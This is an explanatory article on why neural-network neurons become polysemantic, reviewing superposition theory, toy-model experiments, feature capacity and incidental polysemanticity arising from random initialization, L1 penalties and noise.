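# Causes of polysemantic neurons other than superposition

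## What polysemantic neurons are and what superposition claims

An artificial neural network turns its input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation for that input. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Polysemantic neurons are common in trained networks. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than a layer has neurons, so properties must share neurons. Researchers have also proposed other causes, including chance at the start of training and the methods people use to inspect neurons. The cause matters to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes by examining its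 internal numbers, because a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

### Clean neurons and mixed ones

Some neurons respond to a single feature. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines these curve detectors using seven kinds of evidence. As an image that excites one detector is slowly rotated, that detector stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.

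The same network contains a neuron, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a hidden element (headlights look a little like eyes), Olah and colleagues computed images that drive the neuron's activation as high as possible. The images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle shape common to all of them.

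Neurons in language models can respond to stranger mixtures of inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, a small version of the architecture used in current language models. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page.

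*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) cites an experiment that gives a rough idea of how common polysemantic neurons are. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of these explanations captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. The other neurons are not all polysemantic, since a neuron may follow no pattern or GPT-4 may have missed a simple one, but neurons with one clear meaning are plainly the minority. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing a computation from neuron to neuron, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

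### Features and their directions

Calling a neuron's inputs unrelated requires some list of the features a network could respond to. Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a curve" or "mentions a dog", but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat", and neuron 4e:55, which responds to both, counts as monosemantic. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding model has learned that chemists don't yet know. They lean towards a third option, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that it is slightly circular. Whether a neuron is polysemantic therefore depends on which list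 of features is used.

A feature need not sit on a neuron. In a layer with m neurons, the activations for one input form a vector with m entries, which is a point in m-dimensional space, and a feature can correspond to any direction in that space. Suppose the layer represents n features, with values f₁ to fₙ for a given input. In the linear picture, which most work on superposition assumes, the activation vector is the sum

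h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ, the feature direction of feature i, is a list of m numbers. Its first entry gives the strength with which feature i drives neuron 1, its second entry does the same for neuron 2, and so on. A monosemantic neuron has a sizeable entry in one of the n directions, and a polysemantic neuron in several.

Elhage and colleagues defend the linear picture by arguing that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. But the linear picture has exceptions. Chan mentions an experiment on InceptionV1 in which scaling one layer's activations, without changing their direction, switched an image's label from "cougar" to "fire screen".

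### The definition of superposition

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition.

The first condition, interference, is that every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with at least one other's, meaning that their inner product (multiply the lists entry by entry, then add) is not zero. The second, recoverability, is that a single function, called a decoder, can estimate every feature's value from the activation vector to within a stated tolerance. Prieto and colleagues measure recoverability with R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

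Whether features meet the definition depends on which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, a single neuron carrying two features. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), independently of the other, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads positive activations as feature 1 and negative ones as feature 2 is wrong only when both features are present and cancel. Its R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 when p = 0.05. A linear decoder, which can only rescale and shift h, cannot exceed 0.5, however rare the features are. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features are therefore in superposition if the decoder may treat positive and negative values differently, but not if it must be linear.

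*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons. Red lies along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), so the directions are 120 degrees apart and each pair has an inner product of −1/2. All three colours affect neuron 1, while green raises neuron 2 and blue lowers it. As long as no more than two colours are present, every mixture has its own point in the plane, so a suitable decoder can recover the amounts. When all three are present, different mixtures can share a point. A dark red with red, green and blue values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on (1/3, 0), and no decoder can tell them apart. Theories of superposition therefore assume that features are sparse, meaning that each is present in only a small share of inputs.

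Both conditions can hold even in a layer with at least as many neurons as features. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents two features along the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. The inner product of these directions is 0.71, yet solving two equations in two unknowns recovers both feature values exactly. Elhage and colleagues exclude this case with a stricter test, which requires the matrix of all inner products between feature directions to have no inverse. For these two directions, the inverse exists. To explain polysemantic neurons, the superposition hypothesis also needs the number of features the layer represents, n, to exceed the number of neurons, m. Some neurons must then be shared, because each feature must affect at least one neuron and there are fewer neurons than features.

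### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, as an example with two features in a layer of two neurons shows. Let feature A lie along (1, 1)/√2 and feature B along (1, −1)/√2. Since 1/√2 is about 0.71, the activations are as follows.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, with value 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B alone, with value 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
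| A with value 2 and B with value 3 | 3.54 | −0.71 |

Neuron 1 fires for both A and B, while neuron 2 goes up for A and down for B. If A is Korean text and B is the front of a car, both neurons are as polysemantic as any in the literature. But the directions for A and B are perpendicular, because their inner product is ½ × (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = 0, so neither feature disturbs the reading of the other. Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 gives A, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives B. For the last row, this gives A = (3.54 − 0.71)/1.41 = 2 and B = (3.54 + 0.71)/1.41 = 3, the original values.

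Taking the two sums rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that one axis represents only A and the other only B. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to explain why their definition is based on feature directions rather than neuron responses. A rotation changes what every neuron responds to but preserves every inner product between directions.

The two situations call for different interpretability tools. Chan imagines a model of width 10,000. If it represents ten features, a linear transformation might recover them. If it represents a million, no rotation will work, because there are more features than axes. He points out that research on disentangled representations, a large branch of machine learning that tries to separate the underlying factors of a dataset, nearly always assumes fewer factors than dimensions. Its methods may therefore resolve polysemanticity in the first case but not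 help in the second.

### Why one would expect a feature per neuron at all

In some layers, the neuron axes have no special status among the directions that can carry a feature. For example, a language model stores each word as a vector, the word embedding. If we multiply all these vectors by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read them by its inverse, M⁻¹, the model's outputs stay the same but each coordinate of the embedding holds something different. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask what a single coordinate of such a layer means. They say the same of the residual stream, the running sum to which each part of a transformer adds its result.

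Other layers have a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from all other directions. The most common reason is an element-wise activation function, which the network applies to each neuron separately. The most familiar one is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In the rotated example, feature B alone produces (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). The earlier read-out now returns 0.5 for both A and B, although A is absent. If each feature had its own neuron, B would produce (0, 1), which the ReLU would leave unchanged.

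Adding a constant to both neurons before the ReLU would preserve the rotated code. With an offset of 1, the activations become 1.71 and 0.29, and the ReLU changes neither because both are positive. But then the layer might as well not have a ReLU. Activation functions are there for operations such as applying a threshold to a single feature, and the simplest way to do that is to give the feature its own neuron.

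A privileged basis gives a reason to expect features to align with its axes but does not guarantee it, as Elhage and colleagues stress. They use the word "neuron" only for the axes of such a basis. If a neuron responds to both citations and Korean text, that calls for an explanation. A word embedding has no privileged basis, so we should expect its coordinates to mix features, and asking why they are polysemantic is not very meaningful. It is still meaningful to ask whether the embedding has superposition, because the number of features can be compared with the number of dimensions in any layer.

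### The observation and its explanations

Superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity in the responses of neurons. Chan wrote his post because he kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who conflated the two, although most written sources distinguished them. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, had called superposition "one potential cause". In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list it alongside two alternative explanations: perpendicular feature directions that do not line up with the neurons, as in the rotated example, and redundancy, which arises when noise during training spreads one feature over several neurons.

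Chan said he had no "concrete demonstration of non-superposition polysemanticity in real models" and no clear idea of what one would involve. He also said that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity people see. Not knowing what a demonstration would involve is a more serious problem than not having one. In the rotated example, the directions can be inspected because someone chose them. Nobody knows a trained network's features in advance, so both their overlaps and their count n have to be estimated, which requires further assumptions. Two years later, Shi and colleagues reported that nobody had measured how much each competing explanation contributes in a trained model.

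The superposition hypothesis is that neurons are polysemantic because the network has too few dimensions for its features. Another explanation is that the random initial weights can tie two features to the same neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and a sparsity penalty or noise then keeps them together. Training may also settle on a solution that works well with polysemantic neurons and never reach the monosemantic solution that exists. Under some training objectives, a network does better with polysemantic neurons even when it has neurons to spare. Finally, some neurons may only look polysemantic, because the observer has seen too few of their inputs or has divided those inputs into features that the network does not use.

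## The case for superposition as the main cause

Researchers had suspected superposition for some years before anyone demonstrated it. The capacity explanation, that neurons are polysemantic because features outnumber them, took its present form in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. A network that leaves out a useful feature makes errors whenever that feature matters, while a network that includes it makes errors through interference between features. If features are rare enough, interference causes less error than leaving the feature out.

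### Why rare features can share dimensions

In the basic toy model, n feature values pass through a layer of m neurons, and the output has to reproduce them. To estimate feature i, the network takes the inner product of the activation vector with wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and applies a ReLU. Each feature is 0 with a set probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. An importance weight Iᵢ sets how much errors in feature i count.

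If we remove the ReLU, the training loss behaves roughly like

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum over single features shrinks as the network represents more of them, and the sum over pairs grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, representing more features than there are neurons never helps. A feature that is present disturbs the reading of every feature it overlaps with, including absent ones, so the harm occurs as often as the feature does. Making features rarer reduces the benefit of representing them and the harm from overlap together.

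The ReLU breaks this link. Suppose two features have directions with a negative inner product. When only one is present, the raw estimate of the other is negative, and the ReLU correctly turns it into zero. Errors of this kind remain only when both features are present, which happens in a fraction p² of inputs if each feature is independently present in a fraction p. A slightly negative bᵢ lets the ReLU remove errors from small positive overlaps too, but it also shrinks the estimate when the feature is present.

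Shi and colleagues calculate the gain from sharing in their example of two features on one neuron. A network that stores only feature 1 and always outputs 0 for feature 2 has an expected squared error of p. A network that stores both has an error of 2p², because it gets both features wrong when they occur together. At p = 0.05 the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, so sharing the neuron reduces the error by a factor of ten.

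Training can produce superposition when features are often absent. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

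### Neurons that become mixed as features become rarer

In these first networks, features share dimensions, but the hidden layer has no activation function and so no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also put a ReLU on the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

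| Share of inputs in which a feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, one per neuron |
| About 20% to 50% | Three features on their own neurons, three more sharing two neurons |
| 15% | Two features on their own neurons, five sharing three neurons |
| 12% | One feature on its own neuron, six sharing four neurons |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features sharing all five neurons |
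| 4% or less | Ten features, each on a different pair of neurons |

Only the rarity of the features changes from row to row, yet the neurons go from all monosemantic to all polysemantic. In the last row, the network uses every possible pair of its five neurons.

Elhage and colleagues concede that the model has a weakness. Its task is only to copy the features, which doesn't require the hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has adjustable offsets, training makes them all positive and so bypasses the ReLU, as the offset in the rotated example did.

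Elhage and colleagues' next model had to output the absolute value of each feature, which requires the ReLU because features now ranged from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network that doesn't share neurons between features needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. The model had 100 features, with steeply declining importance. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs or more, every neuron was monosemantic. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small group of highly polysemantic neurons carried the less important features, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

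In the middle of this range, clean and mixed neurons coexist in one layer, as they do in InceptionV1 and in language models. Many neurons also have one strongly weighted feature and several weak ones, so their highest activations look clean and the mixing appears at lower activations, a pattern researchers had already noticed in language models. These resemblances are suggestive, but the network has only 40 neurons, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

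### Capacity and how training divides it

How much of a layer does one feature take up? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i, whose term is |wᵢ|⁴. Capacity is therefore 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all others, and it falls towards 0 as the direction overlaps more with them. A feature that the network ignores has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity as "dimensionality", and Shi and colleagues confirm that the two are equal with a short rearrangement.

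In the colour example, three directions of length 1 share two neurons, and each pair has an inner product of −1/2. For each feature, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, so its capacity is 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of neurons.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of a layer's features never sum to more than m, the number of neurons, so 100 features in 40 neurons can have an average capacity of at most 0.4. The sum can also fall below m. If two features in two neurons have directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, their squared inner product is 1/2, which gives each feature a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and a total of 4/3 out of a possible 2.

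Scherlis and colleagues treat training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. A feature's marginal return is how far the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. At the best allocation, all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same marginal return, λ, since otherwise moving a little capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its return is below λ even at zero capacity, and a whole dimension if its return is still above λ at full capacity.

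Whether features share a dimension depends on how the return on capacity changes as a feature receives more of it. If returns diminish, the first half of a dimension is worth more to a feature than the second half, so splitting the dimension between two similar features is better than giving it all to one. If returns increase, shifting capacity to either feature makes further shifts in that direction more valuable. A split is then unstable, and one feature ends up with the whole dimension.

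To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solve a model whose task is to compute Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each hidden neuron squares its input, and the output is the sum of the squares plus a constant. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of fᵢ⁴, which is large when a feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. When k is large, errors in a feature's own contribution add more to the loss relative to interference. If k is at most 3, the value for a bell curve, the best solution represents only the m most important features. If k is greater than 3, features with importance between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions.

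For a feature that is present with probability p and then takes a value spread evenly around zero, k = 1.8/p, so sharing becomes possible once p drops below 0.6. At p = 0.5, a feature is worth storing in part only if it has at least 77% of the importance needed for a full dimension. At p = 0.05, that minimum falls to about 6%, so a wider range of features is worth storing in part when features are rare.

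This account explains why features share dimensions, but it doesn't fully explain why neurons are mixed. The squaring model outputs the squared length of the hidden vector plus a constant. Rotating the hidden vector doesn't change that output, so even a feature with capacity 1 may be spread over several neurons. In the earlier example, the two rotated features, Korean text and car fronts, each have capacity 1, yet both of their neurons are mixed. Scherlis and colleagues name rotation as another cause of polysemanticity but do not pursue it.

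### What should follow if capacity is the cause

If neurons are mixed because there are too few of them, mixing should fall as the width m approaches the number of features n. Once m equals n, every feature can have capacity 1 and sharing neurons brings no benefit. But a modest increase in width may not reduce mixing. In toy models with far more features than neurons, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned, so the number of features per neuron stayed the same. Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition in real networks would shrink, hold steady or grow with scale. A wider model that still has mixed neurons is therefore weak evidence against the capacity view, unless the model is shown to have enough neurons for all its features.

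Separating the features without adding neurons should also reduce performance, because the network would have to drop some features. Elhage and colleagues eliminated superposition from their toy models by training them with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, but the loss rose. They interpret the penalty as removing features below a certain importance. Shi and colleagues cite one experiment consistent with both expectations. Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number of more sparsely connected ones, and polysemanticity fell while accuracy improved.

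If superposition causes polysemanticity, layers that detect rarer features should have more polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, and later layers plausibly detect rarer things (a floppy ear is less common than an edge). The first layer of neurons in a transformer language model is often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if it separates meanings such as those of "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Researchers knew of both patterns before the theory existed, so the patterns are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

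Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. These models run only a small part of their neurons on each input, so extra neurons add little computation. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

### The argument from the number of features

The best reason to favor superposition over other explanations is that language seems to contain far more useful features than any layer has neurons. Language models know about people with only a modest public presence, and Elhage and colleagues point out that these include several of their paper's authors. Such people presumably come up less than once in a million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. A feature for each of them would be extremely sparse, meaning rarely active, and the sparser features are, the less they interfere when they share neurons.

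Chance at initialization can explain why two features share a neuron when another neuron was free. If features outnumber neurons many times over, no neuron is free, and features would share neurons even if initialization and training were ideal. Causes other than superposition could then influence which features share a neuron, but removing those causes would not make the layer monosemantic.

The weak point in this argument is the inference that a network represents features because they would be useful. A network with too few neurons can instead drop features, as the toy models do when features are common. Estimates of how many features a trained layer represents depend heavily on the method used. Even a correct count would show only that some neurons must be mixed, not how many must be or whether much of the observed mixing is avoidable.

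### What later theory has kept and amended

Work from 2025 and 2026 has kept the trade-off between representing features and interference, and has given its central claim stronger support. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a decoder of the 2022 form can recover exactly which features are present if each is either on or off and the directions are suitably spread out. With m neurons and n features, the number of features active at once can be on the order of m/log n if they switch on at random, or √m if recovery has to succeed for every possible combination. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

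Theorists have also linked interference to how loss falls as models grow. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that when superposition is strong, loss should be inversely proportional to model width, and their fit to openly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91 rather than 1. They treated each token as a feature and examined only the final layer, which produces the model's predictions, so the fit provides little evidence about neurons elsewhere.

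Prieto and colleagues found that when features tend to occur together, overlapping directions can help a network reconstruct them. This amends the original argument, which treats overlap as harmful. Such networks arrange related features in clusters and circles instead of spreading them as far apart as possible.

A larger qualification is that a layer can compute far fewer features than it can store. The number of sparse features it can store grows exponentially with its width, m. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose result Shi and colleagues review, studied networks that must be able to compute any task from a large family, such as detecting chosen pairs of features. They showed that, with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, the number of features these networks can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m. In a large layer, this is still far more than m, so the limit leaves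 plenty of room for superposition.

It is less certain that training uses that room. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network achieved a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which suggested computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the training target had accidentally mixed the features, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing.

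Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it served half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors on any one feature more, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The absolute-value network of 2022 did share neurons under squared error, so the outcome depends on both the task and the loss. Having more sparse features than neurons is not enough by itself to make training produce polysemantic neurons.

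## Features that land on the same neuron by chance

A layer can also end up with polysemantic neurons when it has at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in a small network in their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. They call the effect incidental because it comes from the random starting weights and the course of training. The network could do its task just as well without it.

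Before training, every neuron is slightly tied to every feature by chance. Training strengthens the useful ties. If something also rewards the network for keeping few neurons active, each feature gradually concentrates on one neuron, usually the one that had the strongest tie to it at the start. The neuron with the strongest initial tie to dogs may also have the strongest initial tie to airplanes. Early in training the two features hardly affect each other, so that neuron can end up representing both.

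### The model and its three forces

The network is a variant of the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It is an autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its own input, and here m is at least as large as n. Its output is

ReLU(WWᵀx)

where x is the input and W is a table of weights with one row per feature. Row i is the feature direction wᵢ, and its entry wᵢₖ is the strength with which feature i drives neuron k. As in the earlier model, the hidden layer has no ReLU, but this network also has no added constants.

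Every training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. When feature i is present, the hidden activations are therefore the entries of wᵢ, and the network's estimate of feature j is ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ). In a perfect network, every wᵢ has length 1 and every pair of these vectors is at least 90 degrees apart, so the ReLU sets the estimates of absent features to zero.

Lecomte and colleagues add an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations, which gives the layer a privileged basis it would otherwise lack. Among vectors of the same length, the penalty is lowest for those that lie along a single neuron. For example, the absolute entries of (1, 0) sum to 1, while those of (1, 1)/√2 sum to about 1.41.

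The full loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| ]

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In this model, it changes each feature direction at the rate

dwᵢ/dt = (1 − |wᵢ|²) wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ) wⱼ − λ sign(wᵢ)

where t is training time, roughly the number of steps. (The exact rate has a factor of 4 in front of the first two terms. Lecomte and colleagues drop it, which only rescales λ and the time.) They describe the three terms as forces. Feature benefit stretches each direction until its length is 1. Interference pushes a direction away from any other that is less than 90 degrees from it. Regularization, the effect of the penalty, pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, however large or small the weight is.

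### How a feature narrows to one neuron

Suppose for now that there is no interference. Feature benefit makes a weight grow in proportion to its current size, at a rate of (1 − |wᵢ|²) times the weight. The penalty shrinks it at the fixed rate λ. The two cancel for a weight of size

θ = λ / (1 − |wᵢ|²)

so weights above θ grow and weights below it shrink to zero. With λ = 0.01 and |wᵢ|² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.15 then grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.005, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate.

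The threshold rises during training. Lecomte and colleagues observe that the length of wᵢ changes slowly compared with its individual weights, so the forces on the length must nearly balance. This gives

1 − |wᵢ|² ≈ λ Σₖ |wᵢₖ| / |wᵢ|²

If we put this into the formula for θ, λ cancels and the threshold becomes Σₖ wᵢₖ² / Σₖ |wᵢₖ|. This is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more, so unless all remaining weights are equal in size, the smallest is below the threshold and the largest is above it. As the small weights disappear, the average goes up and the next smallest start to shrink. The process stops when one weight is left, with a size just under 1.

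The time this takes depends on λ. If a feature is spread over m′ neurons, its weights are each about 1/√m′ and add up to about √m′. The gaps between weights then widen at a relative rate of about λ√m′. This rate falls as neurons drop out, so the last eliminations are the slowest. Lecomte and colleagues derive that m′ stays near m until time t is about 1/(λ√m), then falls as 1/(λt)², and reaches 1 when t is about 1/λ. They simulated the process with 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001. For these values, their formula gives the following numbers if we ignore constant factors.

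| Training time | Neurons that still carry the feature |
|---|---|
| Up to about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

The penalty must also be weak enough for the process to start. The initial weights are about 1/√m in size, so if λ is much larger than that, every weight is below the threshold at once and the network learns nothing.

### Collisions that last and collisions that don't

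Interference between features is weak at first because their directions are random, with inner products of only about 1/√m. Lecomte and colleagues estimate that the total interference on a feature is of order n/m relative to its feature benefit, so when m is at least as large as n, each feature narrows to fewer neurons largely independently of the others. Interference becomes important later, when two features each have little weight left on most neurons but both have a large weight on the same one.

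Whether the two features stay on the same neuron depends on the signs of their weights. Suppose feature i has a weight of 1 on neuron k, feature j has a weight of −1, and the two features never occur together. When one is present, the ReLU sets the false estimate of the other to zero, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The interference force is therefore zero, so nothing pushes either feature off the neuron. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

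If the weights have the same sign, the collision is malign. Each feature triggers a false estimate of the other, which puts pressure on both weights to shrink. The pressure is wᵢₖwⱼₖ² on wᵢₖ and wᵢₖ²wⱼₖ on wⱼₖ, so it is stronger on the smaller weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the pressure is 0.29 on the larger and 0.38 on the smaller. One or both weights soon drop to zero during training, which ends the collision, and a feature that loses its weight has to rely on a different neuron.

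A network with benign collisions has exactly the same loss as one with a separate neuron for every feature. Its estimates are equally accurate, and its L1 penalty is the same because each feature still uses one weight of about the same size. The loss therefore favors neither arrangement, and the random starting weights determine which one forms. In the trained networks, all weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1, so rotation of the feature directions away from the neuron axes does not explain why these neurons are mixed.

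### How many neurons end up mixed

By symmetry, any neuron is equally likely to be the one most strongly tied to a given feature. The probability that two features share this neuron is therefore 1/m, and in half of these cases the signs are opposite. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, this gives the following predictions.

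| Neurons (m) | Collisions | Polysemantic neurons | Share of features on polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 50% |
| 512 | 64 | 32 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 13% |
| 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 3% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, from about 64 in the narrowest layer to about 4 in the widest, and they report that the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

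The estimate works even for the narrowest layer, which is a little surprising. Counting pairs should give too high a number there, because three or more features often start on the same neuron and are counted as several pairs. With 256 features and 256 neurons, only about 40 neurons start out as the strongest for at least one positive and one negative feature. But features displaced by malign collisions can land in new benign ones. We can model this by giving each neuron one place for a positive feature and one for a negative feature, so that a layer of m neurons has 2m places. If n features end up in random places, with no more than one in each, the expected number of neurons with both places filled is n(n − 1)/(4m − 2). For 256 features and 256 neurons this is about 64, in line with the experiments. This calculation is not in the post, and it assumes that displaced features are equally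 likely to settle in any free place.

The formula also shows why adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent collisions. The number of pairs of features grows with the square of the number of features, so the number of neurons has to grow with the square too. For the same reason, a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday, although there are 365 possible days. With 256 features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons drops below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature. With 10,000 features, the layer needs more than 25 million neurons, whereas 10,000 would be enough if lack of capacity were the only cause.

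The square of the number of features also appears in a proof about sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained separately to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that if a sparse autoencoder has at least n² neurons, then with high probability each of the n features can be matched to a different neuron that, at initialization, is strongly tied to that feature and more weakly tied to all the others. The proof uses this initial difference to show that training aligns each matched neuron with its feature. A width of n² is sufficient, but the result doesn't imply that narrower autoencoders fail.

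### Why the result looks like superposition

Two features in a benign collision point in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in their toy models when features outnumbered neurons. It meets both conditions of Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, since the directions overlap and a decoder with a ReLU recovers both features. It also meets Elhage and colleagues' stricter test, because the matrix of inner products for two opposite directions has no inverse. Someone looking only at this neuron and its two features could not tell whether the network had fewer neurons than features.

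Idle neurons elsewhere in the layer suggest that features don't share neurons only for lack of dimensions, since a network short of dimensions would be expected to use all of them. In the network with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 neurons carry two features each, about 128 carry one, and about 64 are idle. The 128 features that share neurons have a capacity of 1/2 each, and the other 128 have a capacity of 1. The total is 192 out of a possible 256, which leaves a quarter of the capacity unused.

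Such idle capacity is easy to find in a toy model where the features are known. In a trained network, however, a neuron that seems idle may represent a feature that nobody has identified. Lecomte and colleagues left open whether one can distinguish incidental from necessary polysemanticity by examining only the final network, or must also know how training went. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that one cannot infer the source of mixed responses from the responses themselves. They add that one cannot determine the number of features or the geometry of their directions from a list of neuron labels.

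### Noise in place of a penalty

The mechanism needs some pressure to concentrate each feature on few neurons, but the pressure doesn't have to be an L1 penalty. In the 2024 workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue from theory and experiments that noise in the network's activations can also lead to incidental polysemanticity.

Whether noise can do this in a layer without an activation function depends on the noise's distribution. Suppose training adds independent noise ξₖ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each hidden neuron k. The estimate of feature j then includes the noise term Σₖ wⱼₖξₖ before the ReLU. If wⱼ has length 1, the variance of this term is σ², no matter how many neurons the feature is spread across.

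If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), the sum is Gaussian too. Its average and variance fully determine its distribution, so a concentrated direction and a spread-out one receive exactly the same kind of noise. More generally, independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation of the axes, so it cannot make the network prefer directions that line up with neurons.

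Other kinds of noise do single out the axes. The effect depends on the noise's excess kurtosis, which is its kurtosis minus 3 and is negative when the noise has fewer extreme values than a bell curve. If the noise on each neuron has excess kurtosis κ, the noise in the estimate has excess kurtosis κ Σₖ wⱼₖ⁴ when wⱼ has length 1. The sum of fourth powers is 1 for a feature on a single neuron and 1/m for a feature spread evenly over m neurons. The noise in the estimate therefore keeps its original shape when the feature is on a single neuron and becomes more like a bell curve as the feature is spread over more neurons.

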